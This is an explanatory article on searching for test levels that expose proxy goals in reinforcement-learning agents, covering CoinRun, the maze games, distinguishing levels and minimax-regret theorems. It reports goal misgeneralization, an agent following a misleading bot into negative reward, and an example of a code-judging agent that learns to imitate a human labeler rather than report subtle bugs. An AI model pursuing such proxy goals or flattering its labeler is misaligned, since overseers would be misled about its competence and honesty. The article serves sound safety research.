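# Automated search for environments that expose proxy goals in trained agents

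## What is a learned proxy goal, and why search for environments that expose it?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a reward function turns the outcome into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Even when the reward function is correct, the agent can learn a different goal that coincided with the intended one in the situations it met during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known demonstration uses the platform game CoinRun.

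In CoinRun, the character starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places that the character could still reach. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

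An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. In *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 study of a trained CoinRun agent, the policy comes from a neural network that takes in one 64 by 64 pixel image and outputs a probability for each available move. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Langosco and colleagues used a γ of 0.999, so a coin with a reward of 10 adds about 9 to the return if the agent reaches it after 100 steps. Training adjusts the policy to increase its average return.

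A *level* is one fully specified environment, with every platform, enemy and coin in its place. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a level as the result of giving each free parameter a value. The *level space* is the set of all levels that the parameters can describe. CoinRun uses a *level generator*, a program that produces levels at random, building each one from a number called a seed. This is called *procedural generation*. CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a set of 16 such games in which the generator determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when things appear, according to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

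Procedural generation is meant to keep agents from memorizing a few levels, and Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun for this purpose in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more on an unlimited supply, then tested them all on levels they had never seen. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on the new ones. The agent with the unlimited supply, which saw about two million levels, did best. But the training and test levels came from the same generator, which always puts the coin at the far right. An agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads for the right-hand end therefore score the same, no matter how many levels are generated. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels, and it still learned to run to the end.

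A *distribution shift* is a change in the mix of levels between training and use, such as moving the coin. The *true goal* is the one the designer intends, here reaching the coin, and the training reward expresses it correctly. A *proxy goal*, here reaching the right-hand end, is a different goal that requires nearly the same behaviour in training but not in some other levels. *Goal misgeneralization* is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in levels where the two goals require different behaviour. The word "goal" here describes behaviour and does not imply that the network represents the right-hand end, let alone wants to get there.

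An agent that misgeneralizes its goal keeps its skills in a new level but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, whereas a brittle agent loses its skills. When Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) flipped an agent's view upside down in *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent proved brittle and got stuck in one spot.

The same agent also shows why learning the wrong goal can be the worse failure. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot that knew it. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the bot and accumulated negative reward, although standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

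### How little it took to fix CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on sets of levels where some had the coin in a random place. When just 2% of the training levels were like this, the agents missed the coin and ran on to the end far less often, and larger shares helped further. The researchers also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by chance. Even the agent trained without any randomly placed coins got the coin slightly more often than this, so it did not ignore the coin entirely.

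The share needed varies between games, so 2% should not be taken as a general threshold. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games and varied the share of *distinguishing levels*, roughly those in which a policy that is perfect for the proxy goal can do badly on the true one. In two of the games, agents trained on random levels kept pursuing the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this. These shares are all small, so most training levels can stay as they are, provided a person or a program supplies the few distinguishing ones.

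A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues has the same structure. A mouse learns to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, and in training the cheese is always in the upper right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse still goes to the corner. The researchers also tried letting the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner during training. Agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. So an agent can learn a proxy that doesn't perfectly match the true goal in training. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the true goal, either because they depend on simpler features or give feedback more often.

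### Tests that start from a suspicion

In both games, the researchers had a candidate proxy in mind and built test levels to separate it from the true goal. They moved the coin because they suspected that the agent had learned to head for the right-hand end of the level. This method works well for showing that agents can learn proxy goals, but it can miss a proxy that nobody has thought of.

Researchers still largely rely on tests they devise themselves. In a case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), an agent had to reach a goal in the top right corner while avoiding lava. The goal and the lava stayed in the same places throughout training, and the agent learned to follow the wall instead. Its policy was a decision tree, which a person can read, and the researchers made test environments that varied the positions of the goal and the lava. Shah and colleagues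 classify the agent that followed the misleading bot as a case found "in the wild", but even its proxy goal was exposed only after someone thought of pairing it with such a bot.

When the level space is small, researchers can search it exhaustively without first suspecting a particular proxy. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in small mazes, then offered them a choice between two objects. They ran 100 episodes on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. When they gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, although nothing in training had required such consistency. This is good evidence that learned goals extend in a regular way beyond the training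 levels, and that proxies are not unique to CoinRun.

But this kind of enumeration quickly becomes infeasible. The 276 pairs cover only the objects, and a generator made the walls. A maze on a 13-by-13 grid, where each cell is either wall or floor, has 2¹⁶⁹ possible layouts (more than 10⁵⁰), not counting where the cheese goes.

### What a search could add

An automated search uses a score instead of the suspicion. It proposes levels, runs the agent in them, scores each one, and uses the scores to decide which levels to try next. One such score is *regret*, the best return possible in a level minus the return the agent gets there. Suppose the coin sits on a platform halfway along a CoinRun level. A good player would earn a return of nearly 10. The agent that runs past the coin earns 0, so its regret is nearly 10 and the level stands out. The program doesn't need a description of the proxy.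 Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they assume no prior knowledge of the proxy goal or of which levels are distinguishing.

They do assume that the distinguishing levels are available for training once the search finds them, and that the reward is still correct there. The first assumption requires an environment that can produce such levels. No seed of the original CoinRun produces a displaced coin, so a search over its seeds would never find one. Someone first has to make the coin's position a free parameter. This is easier than guessing the proxy, since a designer can free up many parameters without a theory about any of them, but a human still has to decide what may vary.

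A search can also find rare levels faster than random sampling. If a fraction *p* of the generator's levels would expose the proxy, then *n* random draws miss all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, *n* has to be about 3/*p*. The lowest non-zero share that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried was one level in 100,000, which would require about 300,000 random test levels.

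*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured how many fewer episodes a guided search needs than random testing to find a failure. One agent had to keep a simulated human body standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester could easily have run tens of thousands and concluded that it never fell. The researchers trained a second network to predict failure from the starting position, using records of earlier versions of the agent that fell more often. They drew batches of starting positions and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk in each batch. In the median case, this found a fall in 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing. For a simulated racing car, where the failure was hitting a wall, the factor was 198.

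The saving may not carry over from failures of skill, such as falls and collisions, to proxy goals. The method relies on earlier versions of the agent failing in ways related to how the final version fails. A half-trained CoinRun agent fails mostly by dying or getting stuck, which is little help in predicting where the finished agent will run when the coin is somewhere else.

### Searching during training and searching afterwards

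Researchers use search at two different points, and the results mean different things.

During training, the search changes the levels from which the agent learns. The usual alternative, *domain randomization*, draws levels from a fixed random distribution throughout. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed *unsupervised environment design*, which adapts the distribution of levels to the agent. The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, and an *adversary*, the part of the method that proposes or selects levels against the agent, keeps choosing new parameter values as the agent improves. Part of the motivation was that listing every relevant edge case by hand could be impractical or impossible. For proxy goals, the hope is that an adversary that selects levels for high regret will keep returning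 to the rare ones in which the proxy fails, until they make up enough of the training to teach the true goal.

The alternative is to finish training, freeze the agent so that it no longer learns, and then search for levels in which it does badly. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues did this in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, with agents that navigated 3D mazes at human level on average. By optimizing the structure of the maze, they found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. In anything more complex than a maze, running the agent at every step of such a search takes a lot of computation. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) reduces this computation by guiding the search with a less demanding model built from the agent's training data.

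The two can also support each other. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for object positions, lighting and camera angles that made already trained robot policies fail. They then trained each policy further on its own occasional successes in those scenes.

A search on a frozen agent produces a collection of levels that a person can study to work out what the agent is doing. If the search runs during training instead, the result is a different agent. The training has worked if that agent goes to the cheese wherever it is, but people may still not know which proxy it would otherwise have learned.

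Most of the evidence on search and proxy goals concerns search during training, chiefly in experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. They built their games around proxies they had chosen in advance and used that knowledge to grade the results. In experiments on frozen agents, Uesato, Ruderman, Zhao and their colleagues scored levels by whether the agent failed at its task. None of them tried to determine whether a failing agent was competently pursuing some other goal.

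## When can an environment reveal a proxy goal?

A level can reveal a proxy goal only if pursuing the proxy there can make an agent do worse on the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define this condition precisely and prove that ordinary training can leave an agent with a proxy goal when too few training levels meet it.

### Levels, goals and returns

Abdel Sadek and colleagues build their model on the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the starting state, a rule for how likely each next state is given the current state and the agent's action, and a reward function. In an *underspecified* Markov decision process, the designer leaves some parameters free. They write it as ⟨Θ, A, S, I, T⟩, where Θ is the level space, A the set of actions and S the set of states. For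 a given level θ in Θ, I gives the starting state and T gives the dynamics. A level stays the same for a whole episode, whereas in the earlier version by Dennis and colleagues the parameters can change at every time step, for example as forces that push on a simulated robot.

The list leaves out the reward function so that one can compare two goals in the same environment. In a maze game called Cheese in the Corner, a level has a wall layout on a 13-by-13 grid, a starting square for the mouse and a square for the cheese. The true goal gives a reward of 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese, which also ends the episode. The proxy goal gives a reward of 1 the first time the mouse enters the top left corner. The agent never trains on the proxy reward, which is used only for analysis. The discount factor is again 0.999, so a mouse that reaches the cheese in *d* steps gets a return of 0.999 to the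 power *d* − 1, or about 0.98 for a path of 20 steps.

Let V(π, θ) be the average return of policy π in level θ under the true goal, and V′(π, θ) its average return under the proxy goal. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that maximizes V′ there also maximizes V. Training in such a level therefore cannot select against an agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly.

A level is *C-distinguishing*, for C ≥ 0, if at least one policy that maximizes V′ there falls more than C short of the best possible V. The definitions treat the two goals differently because what matters is whether pursuing the proxy makes an agent do worse at the true goal, not whether a cheese-seeking mouse would do badly at reaching the corner.

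Every level belongs to one of the two classes if C is 0, but some levels belong to neither if C is larger. In another of the games, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and the proxy goal is to collect keys whether or not they are needed. Suppose that in some level, the most harm that pursuing the proxy can do is to add a ten-step detour for a spare key before the mouse opens the only chest. The delay reduces the chest's value by about 1%. That level is distinguishing for C = 0 but not for C = 0.1.

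### Sorting the mazes

Whether a maze is distinguishing depends on where the cheese is and on what the mouse can reach.

| Maze | Class for C = 0 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, within reach | Non-distinguishing | The shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese |
| Cheese in the corner, walled off | Non-distinguishing | Every policy earns 0 under both goals |
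| Cheese elsewhere, mouse can reach both cheese and corner | Distinguishing | The mouse can go to the corner and stay there |
| Cheese elsewhere and within reach, corner walled off | Distinguishing | Every policy earns 0 under the proxy goal, so even one that avoids the cheese is optimal for it |
| Cheese elsewhere, walled off | Non-distinguishing | Every policy earns 0 under the true goal, so no policy falls short |

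A corner that the mouse can reach only by passing through the cheese counts as walled off, because collecting the cheese ends the episode.

The maze generator turns each square into a wall with a probability of 25%, which cuts the mouse off from the cheese in about 18% of mazes with the cheese in the corner and about 7% of mazes where it can be anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues count every maze with the cheese outside the corner as distinguishing, which they note is only approximately right. When they set the share of distinguishing mazes to 1%, the true share is therefore closer to 0.93%.

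### Why "possibly"

The full name of the class is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing". The definition requires only that some policy optimal for the proxy does badly on the true goal, and the agent under test may have learned a different policy.

Suppose the corner is 10 steps from the mouse, the cheese is 12 steps from the mouse, and the corner and the cheese are 15 steps apart. One mouse runs to the corner and stays there, for a return of 0. Another runs to the corner and then fetches the cheese, for a return of about 0.98, compared with 0.99 for going straight to the cheese. Both behaviors are optimal for the proxy goal, which rewards only the first visit to the corner. The level exposes the mouse that stays in the corner, but a tester who looked only at the other mouse's return would see almost no sign of the proxy goal.

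In a third game, Cheese on a Dish, the proxy goal is to reach a dish, which sits under the cheese in most training levels. Reaching the dish ends the episode. If the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse can get to the dish without touching the cheese, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns 0 under the true goal, so the level exposes all of them.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter condition for when two goals diverge. In some situation, *every* policy that is optimal for the wrong goal must do very badly on the right one. The dish proxy meets this condition in any maze where the mouse can reach either object without passing through the other, but the corner proxy does not meet it in a maze where the mouse has enough time to visit the corner and then fetch the cheese.

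After finding a distinguishing level, a search must therefore run the agent in it. A good return in one such level does not rule out that the agent has learned the proxy.

### How training can leave the proxy in place

In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment. All other levels in training and deployment are non-distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues focus mainly on the case where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

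Their Theorem 1 concerns the usual training objective, the highest average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Since real training stops short of perfection, they assume that it can end with any policy whose average return is within some small ε of the best possible. They also assume that returns under both goals lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, then there is a policy that

- is within ε of the best possible true return in training,
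- is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and
- falls more than βC short of the best possible true return in deployment.

The proof constructs such a policy one level at a time. This is possible because the policy in the model can depend on the level. The same is true in these mazes, where the agent sees the whole grid. In each C-distinguishing level, the policy follows a proxy-optimal behaviour that loses more than C. In every other level, it follows any proxy-optimal behaviour, which by definition is also optimal for the true goal there.

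Suppose that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. The policy loses nothing in the other 99% and at most 1 per distinguishing level, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most 0.01. A mouse in Cheese in the Corner would lose about 0.01 by taking ten unnecessary steps in every maze.

After the shift, the loss is much larger. Every path to reachable cheese fits within the time limit of 128 steps, so the best return in a solvable maze is at least 0.999 to the power 127, or about 0.88. A mouse that never collects the cheese earns 0, so every solvable maze with the cheese outside the corner is C-distinguishing for C = 0.88. If the cheese can be anywhere, β is roughly 0.92, excluding the unsolvable mazes and the few with the cheese in the corner. The policy's return is then more than 0.92 × 0.88, or about 0.81, below the best possible return.

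The policy loses more than C in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is more than αC. Training therefore rules the policy out once αC is at least ε. A policy that runs to the corner in only half of the distinguishing levels loses less, so it can survive at a higher α.

If α is 0, the policy loses nothing in training, and even perfect optimization cannot rule it out. Friedl and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training but diverge badly elsewhere. A training method that may produce any agent fully capable in training may then produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

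Both results describe what training can produce, but not how likely each outcome is. A policy that always goes to the cheese also satisfies the training condition in Theorem 1. Which policy an agent learns depends on things that α leaves out, such as how the agent perceives the level. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, and in the main experiments six of these grids mark the dish while one marks the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish in just one grid, agents trained on random levels were somewhat resistant to the proxy even at small values of α. Marking it in more grids made agents much more likely to learn the proxy, although the mix of levels was the same.

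An agent's goal also depends on its earlier training, so the levels it trained on last are not enough to predict it. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object and then trained them further to reach another. The agents kept favouring features of the first object, even those the second lacked, and shape generally influenced them more than colour. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

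### Why random testing misses rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training against the highest-regret levels would exclude the policy in Theorem 1, but this requires finding those levels first. Only a distinguishing level could expose the proxy. If 1 level in 10,000 is distinguishing and a tester runs the agent on 256 random levels, the chance that at least one of them is distinguishing is 1 − 0.9999²⁵⁶, or about 2.5%. The chance rises to about 23% if 1 level in 1,000 is distinguishing, and to 92% if it is 1 in 100.

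Even a batch that contains a distinguishing level may not reveal the proxy goal. If the tester draws 256 mazes from the generator that puts the cheese in the corner, about 46 will be unsolvable, and the agent will earn 0 in each. One more 0, from a maze where the mouse ran to the corner and ignored the cheese, lowers the average return by about 0.004. To notice that failure, the tester would have to check which of the roughly 47 failures were avoidable.

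Training covers far more levels than a test does, but rare levels make up the same small share of both. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained for 200 million steps in batches of 256 mazes, with 128 steps in each maze. Training on random levels therefore takes about 6,100 batches, or 1.6 million mazes. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, about 156 of those mazes would have the cheese outside the corner, or one in every 39 batches. When the agent does encounter one, going to the corner still earns the same reward as going to the cheese in the other 255 mazes in the batch.

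Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid the problem in their evaluations by drawing all 256 test levels from a generator that places the cheese anywhere. But a tester who does not know the proxy has no such generator.

### What the designer fixes in advance

A search can expose the proxy goal in CoinRun only after someone has let the coin's position vary, and designers can let many other parts of an environment vary too.

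*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a general model in which a level can determine the starting state, the dynamics, what the agent observes, and the reward. For a self-driving car, the location affects the starting state and the road surface affects the dynamics. Weather and lighting change what the car observes, and the destination changes the reward. The mazes in Cheese in the Corner vary fewer of these elements. The positions of the mouse and the cheese set the starting state, and the walls determine which moves succeed, but the agent always observes the maze in the same way.

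A search cannot expose a proxy goal if the proxy differs from the true goal only along a dimension the designer left out of the level space. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diamond, then offered them a choice between a red diamond and a yellow line. The intended goal was the shape, but the agents tended to go for the yellow line. Suppose the level space had allowed any walls and any positions, but only yellow diamonds. Going to the yellow object and going to the diamond would then require the same behaviour in every level, so every level would be non-distinguishing, and even a search of the entire space would find no sign of the proxy. Friedl and colleagues' result also applies here, because no selection of training levels from this space could separate the two goals.

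An agent that copes with some kinds of variation may still fail under others, so a good result along one dimension is weak evidence about another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses published results for agents that control a simulated robot hand from camera images. Agents trained with a method called PIE-G succeeded about 86% of the time in their training scenes, 60% after large changes in colour, and 16% after large changes in camera view. With another method, SGQN, the colour changes did more harm. The success rate fell from about 89% to 32% after those, and to 51% after the changes in camera view. These figures measure overall success, and the failures may have nothing to do with proxy goals.

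Wibowo and colleagues also list a kind of change outside the level. Running a trained network at lower numerical precision or on different hardware can change which actions it chooses. A search over levels would not cover this unless the tester ran the agent in the form people will use.

The search must also vary the right parameters. The level space of Cheese in the Corner includes every position of the cheese, but the generator for non-distinguishing levels always puts it in the corner. A search that only selects from this generator's levels, or edits only their walls and the mouse's starting square, can never produce a level with the cheese anywhere else. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese, their search produced distinguishing levels even with α at 0. A designer should therefore check both what the level space contains and which parts of it the search can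 reach.

### A reward that holds in unusual levels

The search also relies on the reward for recognizing failures, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the reward may be wrong on distinguishing levels. The risk is small for cheese in a maze, because reaching the cheese means the same thing wherever it is. The risk is greater when the reward depends on a learned classifier or human judgement.

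*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Its designer trains a classifier to recognize grass and dirt, and bases the reward on the classifier's output. The robot then comes across lava. The classifier has never seen lava, so the reward for crossing it is arbitrary, and the robot drives in if that reward happens to be high.

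This robot is maximizing the reward it was given, so it has not misgeneralized its goal. But if a search's level space includes lava and the reward for crossing it is high, the search will pass over a level where the robot drives in, because regret is low, and report a failure where the robot sensibly goes around, because regret is high. A search is especially prone to such errors because it looks for unusual levels, where the designer is least likely to have checked the reward.

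Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The robot considers all the reward functions that would have led to similar behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. Some of these penalize lava and others do not, so a cautious robot avoids it, as it did in simulated tests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future training methods could likewise treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels.

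The problem is harder when the reward is wrong in the levels that would distinguish the two goals. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. All the labels in training are right, so the agent could learn either to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These goals lead to different answers only when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, and in those cases the engineer's label and any reward based on it are wrong. A search that used this reward would give a perfect score to an agent that imitates the engineer and a failing score to one that reports the bug.

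## What should the search look for?

Even with a reliable reward, a search needs a rule that turns an agent's behaviour in a level into a score. Researchers have used the agent's return, its failure rate, a measure called learnability, and regret. The search would favour different levels depending on which of these it used.

### Four scores for the same mazes

Suppose a trained mouse in Cheese in the Corner earns nothing in three mazes, for three different reasons. In the first, walls cut it off from the cheese. In the second, it could reach the cheese but always runs to the corner and stays there. In the third, it heads for the cheese but always gets stuck against a wall. In a fourth maze, for comparison, the mouse takes the shortest path on half of its attempts and earns nothing on the others. Wherever the mouse can reach the cheese, the shortest path is 10 steps, so the best possible return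 is 0.999⁹, or about 0.991.

The success rate *p* is the share of attempts on which the mouse gets the cheese. The failure rate is 1 − *p*. *Learnability* is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Regret, written G, compares the agent's policy π with the best policy π′ for that level:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

| Maze | Return | Failure rate | Learnability | Regret |
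|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walled-off cheese | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mouse always runs to the corner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.991 |
| Mouse always gets stuck at a wall | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.991 |
| Mouse gets the cheese half the time | 0.496 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.496 |

Only the maze where the mouse runs to the corner exposes the proxy goal. A search for low return or a high failure rate cannot distinguish it from the impossible maze, and a search for high learnability selects neither. A search for high regret excludes the impossible maze, because no policy could do better there. But the maze where the mouse gets stuck has the same regret as the maze that exposes the proxy goal. Regret measures only how much return the agent missed, so someone still has to examine the agent's behaviour in the levels the search finds.

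Success rates are ambiguous in the same way, which can mislead a search during training. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) used a language model to write new levels for the game Craftax, guided by the agent's success rates in earlier ones. Each level had its own goal, but the game also rewarded things like collecting resources and eating. Without a further incentive, the agent collected those rewards and ignored the level's goal. A low success rate could therefore mean either that the level was too hard or that the agent was ignoring its goal. The researchers added a bonus for completing the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return in the main game. Ignoring the goal was not goal misgeneralization, because the agent was following rewards it actually received. The bonus also works only during training, since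 a frozen agent no longer learns from rewards.

A success rate also depends on what counts as success. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars in episodes that continued after a collision, so a car that hit something and then reached its destination counted as a success. They added a stricter version of learnability that counts an arrival only if the car didn't collide with anything or leave the road.

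Regret can reveal a proxy goal even when the agent succeeds. In the earlier example, the mouse visits the corner before fetching the cheese, taking 25 steps instead of 12. Its success rate is 1, so its failure rate and learnability are both 0, but its regret is about 0.013. That is far below the regret of any failure, so a search that keeps only the highest-scoring levels would probably discard this one.

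### Why low return leads to impossible levels

Low return is the easiest score to compute because it doesn't require knowing the best possible return. But the best possible return varies between levels. Suppose the mouse in the key-and-chest game opens the only chest it can reach in one maze, and two of the three it can reach in another. Ignoring discounting, the returns are 1 and 2. A search for low return picks the first maze, even though the mouse did everything possible there, while a search for high regret picks the second, where it missed a chest.

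If the level space contains even one unsolvable level, where every policy earns 0, then every policy has a worst-case return of 0. A mouse that fetches the cheese and one that runs to the corner then score the same under a training method that maximizes only worst-case return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general version for levels where even the best policy earns little. Once a policy earns that little everywhere, the objective does not require it to do better in the other levels.

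They also tested low return as a training score. They took three search methods built to maximize regret and made them minimize the agent's return instead. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the mazes that the adversary kept were unsolvable, for most of the training mixes, compared with at most about 18% of random mazes. The adversary's share fell to around 50% as distinguishing levels became more common in the training mix. (The text gives the 50% figure for α = 0, which contradicts the trend it describes, so it probably means α = 1.)

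The agents trained this way did badly even in mazes with the cheese in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the adversary mostly chose levels in which the agent never received reward and so had nothing to learn from. When the researchers used regret as the score, the adversaries quickly stopped choosing mazes with unreachable cheese.

A search for a high failure rate has the same weakness because it favours unsolvable levels. *No Regrets* (2024) isolated this cause in a navigation environment called JaxNav. Agents trained on solvable levels with high failure rates were about as robust as those trained on levels with high learnability, and no other method matched them on both measures. When unsolvable levels were also allowed, selecting for high failure rates performed poorly.

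If a tester can check whether a level is solvable, the agent's failure rate is a reasonable substitute for regret. A shortest-path algorithm can check this in a maze. In a video game or a physics simulation, the only practical way to prove that a level is solvable may be to find a policy that solves it.

### What minimizing the worst regret guarantees

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' Theorem 2, which concerns the *minimax expected regret* objective, is the main theoretical reason to use regret. For any given policy, an adversary picks the distribution of levels that gives that policy the highest average regret. The objective is to find a policy that minimizes this worst-case regret. As in Theorem 1, the researchers allow for imperfect training by accepting any policy within ε of the minimum.

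According to the theorem, every such policy has an average return within ε of the best possible in deployment, whatever mix of levels deployment brings, provided they all belong to the level space. The proof is short:

1. The deployment distribution is one of those the adversary could have picked, so the policy's average regret in deployment is no higher than its worst-case regret.
2. The policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest that any policy can achieve.
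3. That lowest value is 0. The policy can depend on the level, so a single policy can act optimally in every one of them and have no regret anywhere.

The policy's regret in deployment is therefore at most ε. Since regret is the shortfall from the best possible return, this proves the theorem.

The result does not depend on α, the share of distinguishing levels in training. A mouse that runs to the corner can satisfy the ordinary objective when distinguishing mazes are rare enough, but not the minimax objective for any small ε, because the adversary can put all the weight on one maze where the mouse loses 0.991.

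Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy that stays within ε of the best possible return under every distribution of levels must satisfy the minimax objective to within ε. Other training methods might happen to produce such a policy.

The theorem assumes a perfect adversary. If the regret on the adversary's levels falls short of the worst regret by up to η, the guarantee weakens to ε + η. An adversary that never finds a maze with displaced cheese could fall short by 0.99. Since returns lie between 0 and 1, a guarantee that the agent is within 0.99 of the best return is almost useless.

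The first step of the proof also applies to a frozen agent, however it was trained. If the agent's regret is at most ε in every level, its average return is within ε of the best possible under any mix of those levels. But a tester could establish this guarantee only by bounding the regret across the whole level space. If a search finds a level with a regret of 0.2, the worst-case regret is at least 0.2 and could be much higher.

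### When the agent cannot see the whole level

Step 3 of the proof fails if the agent sees only part of the level. Two levels can then look the same but require different actions, so no single policy is optimal in both.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that mixes ordinary mazes with T-shaped ones. In a T-maze, the goal is at the end of one arm, but the agent cannot see which. Choosing correctly earns 1 and choosing wrongly earns −1. The agent can do no better than guess, for an average return of 0. Its regret is 1 in both versions, because a policy that always turned the right way for that version would earn 1. Beukman and colleagues call this *irreducible regret* because training cannot remove it.

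The agent can earn at most 0.9 in the ordinary mazes, so its regret there is at most 0.9. An adversary that maximizes regret will therefore keep choosing T-mazes, where the agent has nothing more to learn, and stop offering the mazes where the agent could still improve.

For agents with a partial view, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker bound on regret, ε + *g*. The term *g* is the lowest worst-case regret that any available policy can achieve, minus the lowest average regret that any of them can achieve in deployment. In the example, the lowest worst-case regret is 1. If deployment consists only of ordinary mazes that one policy can solve, the lowest average regret is 0, so *g* is 1. The bound then allows the agent to fall 1 + ε short of the best return, which is at most 0.9. An agent could pursue a proxy goal and earn nothing in every ordinary maze, and still satisfy the minimax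 objective, as long as it chose each direction with equal probability in the T-mazes.

Beukman and colleagues' refinement, *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*, works in rounds. The first round finds a minimax-regret policy and the levels its adversary chooses. The next round sets those levels aside and minimizes the worst regret over the rest. It keeps the agent's behaviour fixed in any situation that could have arisen in the levels set aside, so the agent does no worse on them. The rounds continue until the adversaries have covered every level. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round preserves the original worst-case guarantee and never increases the worst regret among the levels still to be covered. In the example, the second round would turn to the ordinary mazes, where an agent pursuing a proxy would now have the highest regret.

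They tested an approximate version, ReMiDi, on a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. The adversary decides whether to show the agent which one. When the answer is visible, the agent earns 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. When it is hidden, these rewards become 10 and −10. Guessing has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while regret is at most 2 when it is visible. A standard regret-based method trained almost entirely on hidden answers, and its agent did little better than guess even when it could see the answer. ReMiDi's agent always chose correctly when the answer was visible. With hidden answers, both agents were right about once in 64 attempts, the best rate possible by guessing.

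Beukman and colleagues built their test environments to contain a lot of irreducible regret. They note that such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates of regret are too crude to single it out. Their algorithm also requires knowing which observations the earlier levels could have produced, which may be impractical in other settings. They did not test the algorithm on proxy goals.

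The same problem would affect tests of frozen agents. A search for high regret would rank T-mazes highest, even though the agent does as well in them as any policy with the same observations could. To avoid these false alarms, a tester would have to compare the agent with a policy that sees no more than the agent does.

### Estimating regret

Computing regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues can calculate it because their games are small. In Cheese in the Corner, the best return follows from the length of the shortest path to the cheese. For the keys and chests, the program compares 21,600 possible orders of collection in each maze. Their *oracle-latest* estimator subtracts the agent's recent average return from the best possible return. They use it to simulate a better estimator than most environments allow.

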